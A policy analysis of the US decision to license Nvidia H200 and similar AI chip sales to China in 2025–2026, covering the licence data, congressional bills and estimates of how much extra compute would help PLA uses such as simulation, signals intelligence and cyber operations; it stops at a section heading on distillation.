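# Selling AI chips to a strategic rival and the military balance of power

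## The chips, the sales to China and the question of relative power

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence models run on. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the accelerators sold on the open market. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which accelerators can be sold to China, its main military rival, but in December 2025 it reopened part of that trade. The dispute over this decision is about how the sales change what each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies can do relative to the other's. Accelerators are dual-use goods, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. The same chip can run a shopping assistant or sort satellite images. The closest precedent is the limits the United States placed on exports of large computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

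### What an AI accelerator does

An accelerator does thousands of multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works through a program a few steps at a time. This suits AI because a model is mostly a huge set of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means multiplying them with the user's input. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), only a few companies can manufacture such chips, which also depend on high-bandwidth memory that is in short supply.

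The main measure of an accelerator's performance is the number of operations it performs per second, which depends on the precision, or how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the present dispute, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. American export rules account for this difference by multiplying the rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. The result, called "total processing performance", is about 15,800 for the H200 at either precision.

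Fast arithmetic is of no use if the data arrive late, so memory bandwidth matters too. The H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, fills 70 billion bytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce the next word fragment of an answer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ceiling of about 69 fragments per second for a single user, however quick the arithmetic. (Operators raise the total by serving many users from each reading.)

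Training speed also depends on the links between chips. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results after every step, and the chips sit idle when the links are slow. The H200's direct links carry 900 gigabytes per second.

Training makes a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. Both use compute, the amount of calculation available. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every word fragment in the training data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion fragments, about the scale of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024, therefore needs some 6.3 trillion trillion operations. Ten thousand H200s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed would finish in about 18 days. The most advanced models of 2026 need far more. Inference takes only about two operations per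 parameter for each fragment, but every question requires new computation, so a country's stock of accelerators limits both how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run at once.

### Relative gains and security externalities

The balance of power is the relative military capability of states. Ordinary trade theory doesn't account for it. Two parties trade because both expect to be better off, and economists measure the absolute gain of each. A government that fears war also has to consider relative gains, meaning which side gains more, because its army's chances in a war depend on how strong the opponent is.

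The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that trade raises the potential military power of every country that takes part in it. Trade lets a country use its labour and capital more efficiently, and the resources it saves can go to the armed forces. A trading partner's added strength is a benefit if the partner is an ally and a danger if it is an adversary. This effect on the military strength of the trading states is called a security externality, because the buyer and seller leave it out of the price. When a company exports to an adversary, for example, neither it nor its customer pays for the extra defence that the exporter's country may need afterwards. Only a government can correct for this, through a tariff, a licence or a ban.

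In a simple example, country A, the seller, has an income of 100, and country B, the buyer, has an income of 60. Each spends a tenth of its income on arms.

| Situation | Income of A | Income of B | Arms of A | Arms of B | A's arms divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 60 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 1.67 |
| Trade in ordinary goods | 104 | 72 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
| Trade in a dual-use good | 104 | 72 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 1.20 |

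In the second row both countries are richer and have more arms, but A is weaker relative to B. If the share of income that goes to arms stays fixed, this happens whenever B's income grows by a larger percentage than A's. It can happen even when A gains more in total, because a gain of 5 units on A's income of 100 is proportionally smaller than a gain of 4 on B's income of 60. If trade instead added 8 per cent to A's income and 3 per cent to B's, A would become both richer and stronger relative to B.

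The third row is closer to the case of chips because B's armed forces also use some of the imported goods directly, which adds another 1.5 units of military strength.

A can respond by buying more arms to restore the old ratio. After trade in ordinary goods, it must spend 12.0 on arms, which leaves 92 for everything else. That is more than the 90 it had before trade, so A can keep its military lead and still be better off. After trade in the dual-use good, it must spend 14.5 on arms, which leaves 89.5, so A is worse off than before trade.

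The figure of 1.5 does not come from any theory. For AI chips, it depends on how much use armed forces have for large-scale computing, how much of that computing they get through civilian companies, and what China could obtain without the sale. This last factor is called foreign availability. If B can buy equivalent chips elsewhere or make them itself, refusing the sale costs A 4 units of income and leaves B's forces about as strong as they would have been with it. Supporters of the sales rely heavily on this argument. They also argue that American chips keep China dependent and slow the growth of its own chip industry.

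### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. The Biden administration feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and shrink the American lead in AI. The original rule covered chips with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 billion bytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the fast arithmetic but had slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which suited inference because it had high memory bandwidth, though its arithmetic speed was well under the limit. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well. It relented that summer, but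 by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The larger change came after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. ABC News reported that in December Trump announced Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, which he called a tariff. This payment resembles the tax that Gowa's argument would suggest, but it does not vary with the damage a sale does, as a tax must to correct an externality. The rate is the same for a car maker as for a company with military ties.

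BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips had faced a presumption of denial, and BIS would now consider them case by case. The upper limit is a total processing performance of 21,000, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 at roughly 36,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the main conditions: applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips have been independently tested in the United States. The requirement on the buyer is an end-use safeguard, a licence condition or technical measure meant to keep an exported item to its declared use. It addresses the risk of diversion, the movement of the item to a user or use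 that the licence does not allow.

Buyers needed a Chinese import licence, granted case by case, as well as an American licence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Chinese companies run data centres abroad, so these chips still add to the computing power they control.

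Republicans and Democrats both criticised the policy. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July 2026, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, attacked the 31 May guidance, which he read as letting Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, replied that companies without a licence for such chips should report the violation themselves.

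The pressure rose sharply in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month. He has since told Congress that some Nvidia chips did end up in China, Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

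Within a week of his resignation, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, although its licences remained valid. In the same week, the administration moved to block Chinese companies from renting remote access to the newest chips in data centres outside China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in an interview that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (quoted in ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In early December 2026, the January rule still stood, Blackwell chips remained off limits for direct export, and Nvidia was not using its H200 licences.

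### The licence records

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. ABC News puts the exact figure at 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026.

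These approvals cover export, re-export or transfer to companies that are in China, have their headquarters there or have a Chinese parent company. Some of the chips may therefore have been bound for other countries from the start. The total is probably not final, since Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE was among the latest companies to receive approval.

The shares below combine Nvidia and AMD chips and count subsidiaries with their parents. The buyer-by-buyer numbers come from ABC News and EconoTimes.

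| Buyer | Business | Chips approved | Share of total | Did the committee name it as a listed military company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 150,000 | 17.0% | Yes |
| ByteDance | Owner of Douyin | 150,000 | 17.0% | No |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | 75,000 | 8.5% | Yes |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 75,000 | 8.5% | No |
| Kuaishou | Short video | 75,000 | 8.5% | No |
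| Baidu | Search, AI models | 43,000 | 4.9% | Yes |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 0.5% | Yes |
| All others | | about 308,000 | 35.0% | |

The list in the last column comes from the defence act for 2021. In it, Congress ordered the Pentagon to name each year the companies operating in the United States that it judges are owned or controlled by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or contribute to the Chinese defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's programme for moving technology between civilian and military users. The main legal consequence is that, since June 2026, the Pentagon may not contract with a company on the list. The list does not prohibit exports. BIS keeps a separate Entity List for that purpose, and companies on it can receive American goods only under licences that BIS will probably refuse. A place on the Pentagon's list means the Pentagon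 has officially found that a company has military ties, in a fairly broad sense. It does not establish that the company passes computing power to the PLA, and Tencent and Alibaba both deny being military companies.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a White House security official under President Biden, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review. The department answered that the January rule places significant additional security requirements on applicants. McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the 31 per cent is a share of approvals. Some of the buyers other than Tencent also reportedly joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved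 their orders. Counting only Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025, the share is 17 per cent, still a large allotment to a company the Pentagon had already named.

### How many chips arrived

Few of the approved chips had shipped by mid-July. The BIS tables of 11 May carry the label "Approved, not shipped", and that month Reuters found no deliveries to the ten or so companies with clearance. On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but amounted to a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

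Nvidia's revenue gives a firmer measure of the sales to China. In the quarter to 26 July, the first H200 sales there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), or less than $890 million. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no such revenue from China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November, when she announced the halt, that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there that quarter. This was 2.2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue for the same period.

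At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion buys roughly 69,000 to 96,000 H200s. The previous quarter could add at most about 36,000, for an upper bound near 130,000, or 15 per cent of the approved total. Reuters' sources suggested a similar order of magnitude, saying that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and AMD's deliveries, which remain unknown. The licensed trade alone was modest by Nvidia's standards, but 10,000 H200s are enough for the 18-day training run described earlier.

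### The bills in Congress

Three bills would move part of this policy from the administration's discretion into law. The AI Overwatch Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress a say over advanced chip exports. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to curb smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines.

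By July congressional leaders were preparing to attach all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. This time the Megaspeed affair weakened the company's position, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his consent in the first week of December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

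All three measures are in the final text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. According to McGuire, cited by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, the MATCH Act is softer than the original but would still stop the use of American technology in several critical tools that suppliers may now export to China. He also said the Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips. As of 9 December the House had not voted but could do so within days. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The sales ban applies to Blackwell-class chips, one generation above the H200, so it would not by itself end the case-by-case licensing that began in January.

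## What armed forces and intelligence agencies do with large-scale computing

How much a chip sale strengthens a rival depends partly on what its armed forces and intelligence agencies would use the chips for. Physics simulation needs very precise arithmetic. Training a large AI model takes thousands of linked accelerators. Mass inference, which means running trained models on large amounts of data, also takes many accelerators, but they can work separately. Drones and missiles need small chips that use little power. Data-centre accelerators such as the H200 are best suited to training and mass inference.

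The benefit of extra chips varies just as much. Doubling the number of chips can double the number of intercepted phone calls an agency translates, but it makes an airflow simulation only about a fifth more detailed and barely helps with guessing the key to a modern cipher.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI is its own requests for proposals from suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to find the AI-related requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and used the same model to translate them. They then read a large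 subset themselves and referred to the original Chinese.

The PLA wanted AI for nearly every part of gathering information and acting on it. It asked for software to forecast unrest from news and social media, recognise camouflaged soldiers, work out satellite orbits, produce deepfakes and screen the online activity of thousands of people. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines or countering American satellites. Most requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests reviewed included none for major weapons systems.

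The procurement requests show what PLA offices wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether those offices ever received working products. Their data leave out classified procurement, which probably covers most work on nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and data storage. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The documents have since gone offline and the researchers withheld references to them, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

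Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls will help the PLA, citing its requests for American chips and for Chinese models trained on such chips. These requests are good evidence of demand, but they don't show which tasks would stall without the chips, because the study gives no computing requirement for any of them. The computing amounts given below for each use are therefore rough estimates based on published chip speeds and typical model sizes.

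### Weapons and aerodynamic simulation

To simulate a missile in flight, engineers give a program the missile's shape, the properties of its materials and the state of the air around it. The program divides space into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and speed change in each cell over thousands or millions of tiny time steps. Engineers use the results to predict drag, heating and stress. Weapons laboratories use the same general approach to predict how a nuclear warhead would behave as it ages.

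Making a simulation more detailed takes much more computing power. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the work grows sixteenfold. Ten times the computing power therefore makes the detail only about 1.8 times finer.

The United States has depended heavily on simulation since it stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Its main machine for this is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The NNSA (2024), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, expects it to help evaluate their performance, safety and reliability without explosive testing. A Livermore official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) said it could account for factors such as manufacturing imperfections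 and hostile environments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) also plans to run machine-learning tools alongside the simulations. Before the machine moved to classified work, a team led by Georgia Tech used it to publicly demonstrate a rocket aerodynamics simulation. The project's leader said in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* that the method could handle problems orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones.

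Most such programs use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much cruder numbers, and an 8-bit format keeps little more than one significant digit. Nvidia rates the H200 at 34 trillion double-precision operations per second, or 67 trillion on its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. With 8-bit numbers the tensor cores reach about 1,980 trillion, some 30 times as many. (Nvidia's headline figure of 3,958 trillion applies only when half of a model's numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.)

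Nvidia has since cut double-precision speed further to make room for AI arithmetic. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), the Blackwell B200 performs about 40 trillion double-precision operations per second and the later B300 only about 1.2 trillion. The H200, which the January rule allows Nvidia to sell, is therefore faster at double-precision matrix arithmetic than the newer chips that the rule excludes.

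Software can make up part of the difference. The Ozaki scheme splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces on fast low-precision circuits and combines the results. Nvidia added a version to its standard mathematics library in October 2025, and *FP8 is All You Need* presents the method as a replacement for most double-precision hardware. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment, based on measurements from 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks. The scheme speeds up the multiplication of dense matrices, but much double-precision work takes other forms. Flow simulations, for example, mostly update each cell from its neighbours.

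China can simulate physics at the largest scale without American accelerators. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, performed 2.198 quintillion double-precision operations per second on the standard test, against 1.809 quintillion for El Capitan. LineShine kept first place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It has no accelerators and runs on the LX2, a Chinese general-purpose processor. Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC’26* (2026) gives the LX2's speed as 60.3 trillion double-precision operations per second and its power as 690 watts, both close to the H200's. El Capitan leads only on a test that allows lower precision, by about two to one. LineShine belongs to Shenzhen's national supercomputing centre, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2021 along with other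 Chinese supercomputing organisations, citing military uses of their machines.

Sold chips could add to this capacity. About 41,000 H200s would match LineShine's theoretical peak. Nvidia may have delivered at most about 130,000, which would equal roughly three more LineShines if a single owner linked them all. But having four LineShines instead of one would make a simulation only about 1.4 times more detailed. Engineers also have to check their programs against real measurements, and China has conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. Routine aerodynamic work needs far smaller machines.

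### Code-breaking and signals intelligence

Signals intelligence is the collection of other people's communications and electronic emissions. Much of what an agency collects is encrypted, and the simplest way to read it is to try every possible key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, has at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A million accelerators, each trying ten billion keys per second, would need about a million billion years to try them all, and ten times as many accelerators would still need a hundred thousand billion years. Code-breakers therefore look for stolen keys, badly written software or a mathematical shortcut. Probasco and colleagues describe a PLA request for AI to stress-test encryption methods, including one that is probably a cipher the Japanese government used until 2013. They suggest that the PLA may want to read old recordings as well as current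 traffic.

Intelligence agencies collect more readable messages than their staff can get through. Speech-recognition and language models turn recordings and documents into transcripts, translations and alerts. The PLA asked for live translation of foreign audio and video, translation of Ukrainian documents, and software that recognises the voices of key leaders.

Translating recorded conversations is a mass inference task, so capacity grows in proportion to the number of chips. A minute of speech is roughly 200 word fragments, and its translation is about 200 more. A 70-billion-parameter model on one H200, running at 40 per cent of the chip's rated 8-bit speed, could translate about 1.2 million minutes a day. Several Chinese internet companies have reportedly obtained 10,000 H200s each. That many chips could translate about 12 billion minutes a day, or more than eight minutes for every person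 in China. Real systems would manage less, and transcription takes further computing. Even so, extra chips would let an agency search conversations that it now stores but never examines.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

The clearest recent case of advanced AI producing a result of intelligence value also comes from cryptography. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the companies recommend moving to different algorithms. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.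 Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before the announcement and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) pointed out that no one has disclosed whether the weaknesses only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the algorithms or break them completely. The amount of computing involved is also secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography, was at risk. His advice is for planning and doesn't confirm which algorithms the companies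 found weak. CyberScoop took the joint statement to suggest that the companies are not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography.

Anthropic had already published weaker results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also used it to improve an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Neither result touched a system in actual use. (A later set of Anthropic papers, on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum algorithms, is unrelated to the December findings.)

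A weakness in deployed cryptography is valuable to whoever learns of it first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. It warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Changing algorithms later does not protect messages that an adversary has already stored. The NSA added that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). British officials confirmed the discovery and, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

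Chip sales matter here mainly because chips are needed to train models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours. If the December discoveries were similar, the scarce ingredient was a model good enough at mathematics. Producing such a model takes an enormous training run, but a few chips could then be enough to run it for the research. Two companies made the discoveries independently, so others with comparable models could probably do the same. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

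### Satellite imagery

A vision model compares each part of a satellite picture with patterns from its training and lists the objects it finds, with their positions. Other software compares the list with earlier pictures and reports what has moved. The PLA asked for programs that recognise targets by combining ordinary photographs, video and radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. It also wanted software to assess damage after a strike.

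Analysing images of the Earth's land takes little computing power. At half-metre resolution, the land surface comes to about 600 trillion pixels. A typical detection model performs about 400,000 operations per pixel, so one H200 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed would process all of them in about a week. A larger model that also describes each scene in words might need 50 H200s to finish in the same time. Analysing continuous video takes more computing power.

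An army will usually run short of fresh images before it runs short of chips, because satellites pass over a place only at certain times and can send only limited data to the ground. It also needs labelled examples of what it is looking for. The PLA lacks classified imagery of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars, among other data, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by the CSET researchers.

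### Submarine tracking

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. A detection system combines recordings from underwater microphones with measurements of temperature, salinity and background noise, which affect how far sound travels. It outputs a set of likely positions, each with a probability.

Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for AI to use in undersea detection, and they connect these with Chinese concern about American submarines, which are harder to detect than China's own. The PLA wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar data, draw three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and forecast the layers of warm and cold water that bend sound. It also asked for storage and computing resources, so the work needs more than a trivial amount of both.

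Most of that computing probably goes into modelling the ocean, which is again largely high-precision simulation. The sound itself is a small amount of data: a thousand microphones taking 10,000 readings a second each produce ten million numbers a second in total, about a fifth of the number of pixels from one high-definition video camera. Better models can pick a fainter signal out of the noise, but only if a microphone was close enough to record it, so the PLA would probably gain more from extra sensors in the right waters than from extra accelerators.

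### Cyber operations

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and a way to exploit it before a defender finds and repairs it. Language models now do much of this work. They read the program's code, predict where it might fail, run tests and report the flaws they confirm. This requires a large training run to produce a very capable model, and mass inference to run many copies of it at once.

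Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to process each word fragment, and reads and writes ten million fragments to check one program for flaws. An H200 chip would take about 40 minutes to do this under good conditions, so 10,000 of them could check some 340,000 programs a day. Further searches become less useful once they start finding the same flaws. An attacker also has to reach the target's network, and defenders with equal computing can repair their software first.

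Governments and companies expect AI-powered cyberattacks to matter soon. In June 2026 the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of them, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on its cybersecurity risk scale and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

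The PLA's public requests from 2023 and 2024 were less ambitious. Many were for routine network security. One was for a platform that would lure intruders into decoy systems and trace where they came from. The researchers were often unsure whether such products would contain any AI. The requests also predate the models behind the 2026 warnings, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA would do with more computing now.

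### War gaming and decision support

Commanders want to know what an enemy will do next and which of their own options is best. A decision-support system may take in intelligence reports, maps, the state of each unit and news, and produce a summary, a forecast or a ranked list of plans. A war-gaming system simulates a battle many times and records which plans tend to win. Some of these systems learn by playing against themselves, a form of reinforcement learning.

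Some of the PLA's requests were for forecasts of political events from news, social media and business data, and at least one was for help with operational commanders' planning. Chinese leaders are interested in such systems partly because they doubt the judgement of their own officers. According to The Decoder, the PLA already uses AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour.

Language-model assistants for a military staff need little hardware. If 10,000 officers each used a million word fragments a day, about 20 H200s could serve them with a 70-billion-parameter model. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, takes more. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind trained each version of AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, on 16 of Google's AI chips for 14 days, during which a version could go through up to 200 years of play. StarCraft has fixed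 rules that the program can run exactly, but nobody has such rules for a war over Taiwan, and China has fought no major war since 1979. A system trained on wrong assumptions about missiles or morale will find plans that win only under those assumptions, however many games it plays.

### Groups of drones

A drone that has to act when its radio link fails must carry its own computer. The computer takes in camera images and position data, runs a compact vision model and outputs steering commands. Drones in a group also exchange positions and divide up tasks. The PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also sought software to train and test such control using reinforcement learning.

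An H200 draws up to 700 watts, more than a small quadcopter needs to fly, so drones carry chips that draw from a few watts to a few tens of watts. Developers use data-centre accelerators earlier, to train the vision model and practise group tactics in simulation. This takes far less computing than training a large language model. Radio jamming, battery life and the number of drones a country can build are tighter limits than computing, and the war in Ukraine has shown that an autonomous drone can work and still be far from effective on a contested battlefield.

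### Sensitivity to extra accelerators

Sensitivity is how much more a user could do with ten times as many data-centre accelerators if nothing else changed. The ratings are judgements based on the estimates above.

| Use | Main type of computing | Rough amount | Other main limits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and aerodynamic simulation | High-precision simulation | Tens of thousands of processors for the largest machines, far fewer for routine work | Test data, quality of the programs | Low to moderate |
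| Trying every cipher key | Simple repeated operations | Beyond any data centre | Length of the key | Almost none |
| Finding mathematical weaknesses in ciphers | Large training run, then modest inference | An advanced model, plus about 60 hours of work in the HAWK case | Whether a weakness exists | High, through training |
| Translating and sorting intercepted messages | Mass inference | One H200 per 1.2 million minutes of speech a day | Access to messages, encryption | High |
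| Satellite imagery analysis | Inference | 1 to 50 H200s to scan all land once a week | Fresh images, labelled examples | Low to moderate |
| Submarine tracking | Inference and high-precision ocean simulation | Small for sound, larger for ocean forecasts | Sensors, physics of sound | Low |
| Cyber operations | Large training run and mass inference | About 40 minutes of one H200 per program examined | Access to targets, speed of repairs | High |
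| War gaming and decision support | Reinforcement learning and inference | About 20 H200s for a staff of 10,000, more for self-play | Realism of the simulation, combat experience | Moderate |
| Control of groups of drones | Small chips on the vehicle, some training in data centres | A few watts to tens of watts per drone | Radio links, batteries, production | Low |

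## How civilian AI models reach the military

Most of the Chinese companies named in the licence records run shops, games, video apps or taxi services, and they would presumably use their H200s for those businesses. The PLA could still benefit, because it can use the AI models that such companies train. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chips sold to civilian companies enable them to train better AI models.
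2. The armed forces can adopt those models.
3. Adopting them improves military performance.
4. A sale to a civilian company therefore has a military effect.

A civilian AI model can reach the military without anyone breaching an export licence. The chips can stay in the buyer's data centre, where an inspector would find them being used exactly as the buyer declared. End-use safeguards against chip diversion therefore don't prevent the transfer.

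The sale has no military effect by this route if the company would have trained an equally good model on other chips, or if the PLA could get an equally good one from another country. Even if the sale does have an effect, the argument doesn't establish how large it is.

### From chips to better models

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI. The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that better engineering probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. Extra chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and experiments use most of the compute at AI companies.

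Chinese developers have found ways to use less computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said they rely on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each word fragment. He attributed their shortage of computing power to American export controls, the limited performance and supply of Chinese chips, and a lack of capital.

Zhipu is the hardest case for the premise. The company is on the Entity List, so it can hardly buy American chips legally. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to the report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was considered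 too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

So a company with no legal supply of American chips had nearly caught up in a field of obvious military value. Zhipu may have used chips it bought before the listing or rented abroad, and it might have caught up sooner with more of them. Even so, the case suggests a chip shortage can sometimes delay a capability by only a few months.

McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Zhipu also reportedly trains models on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more Chinese chips for inference. American chips would add little if Huawei could make as many good chips as Chinese companies wanted. But as long as Huawei's chips are scarce, an H200 adds to the total computing power available to those companies.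 Even an H200 used only to run a shopping assistant can free a Huawei chip for other work.

### Distillation as a substitute for chips

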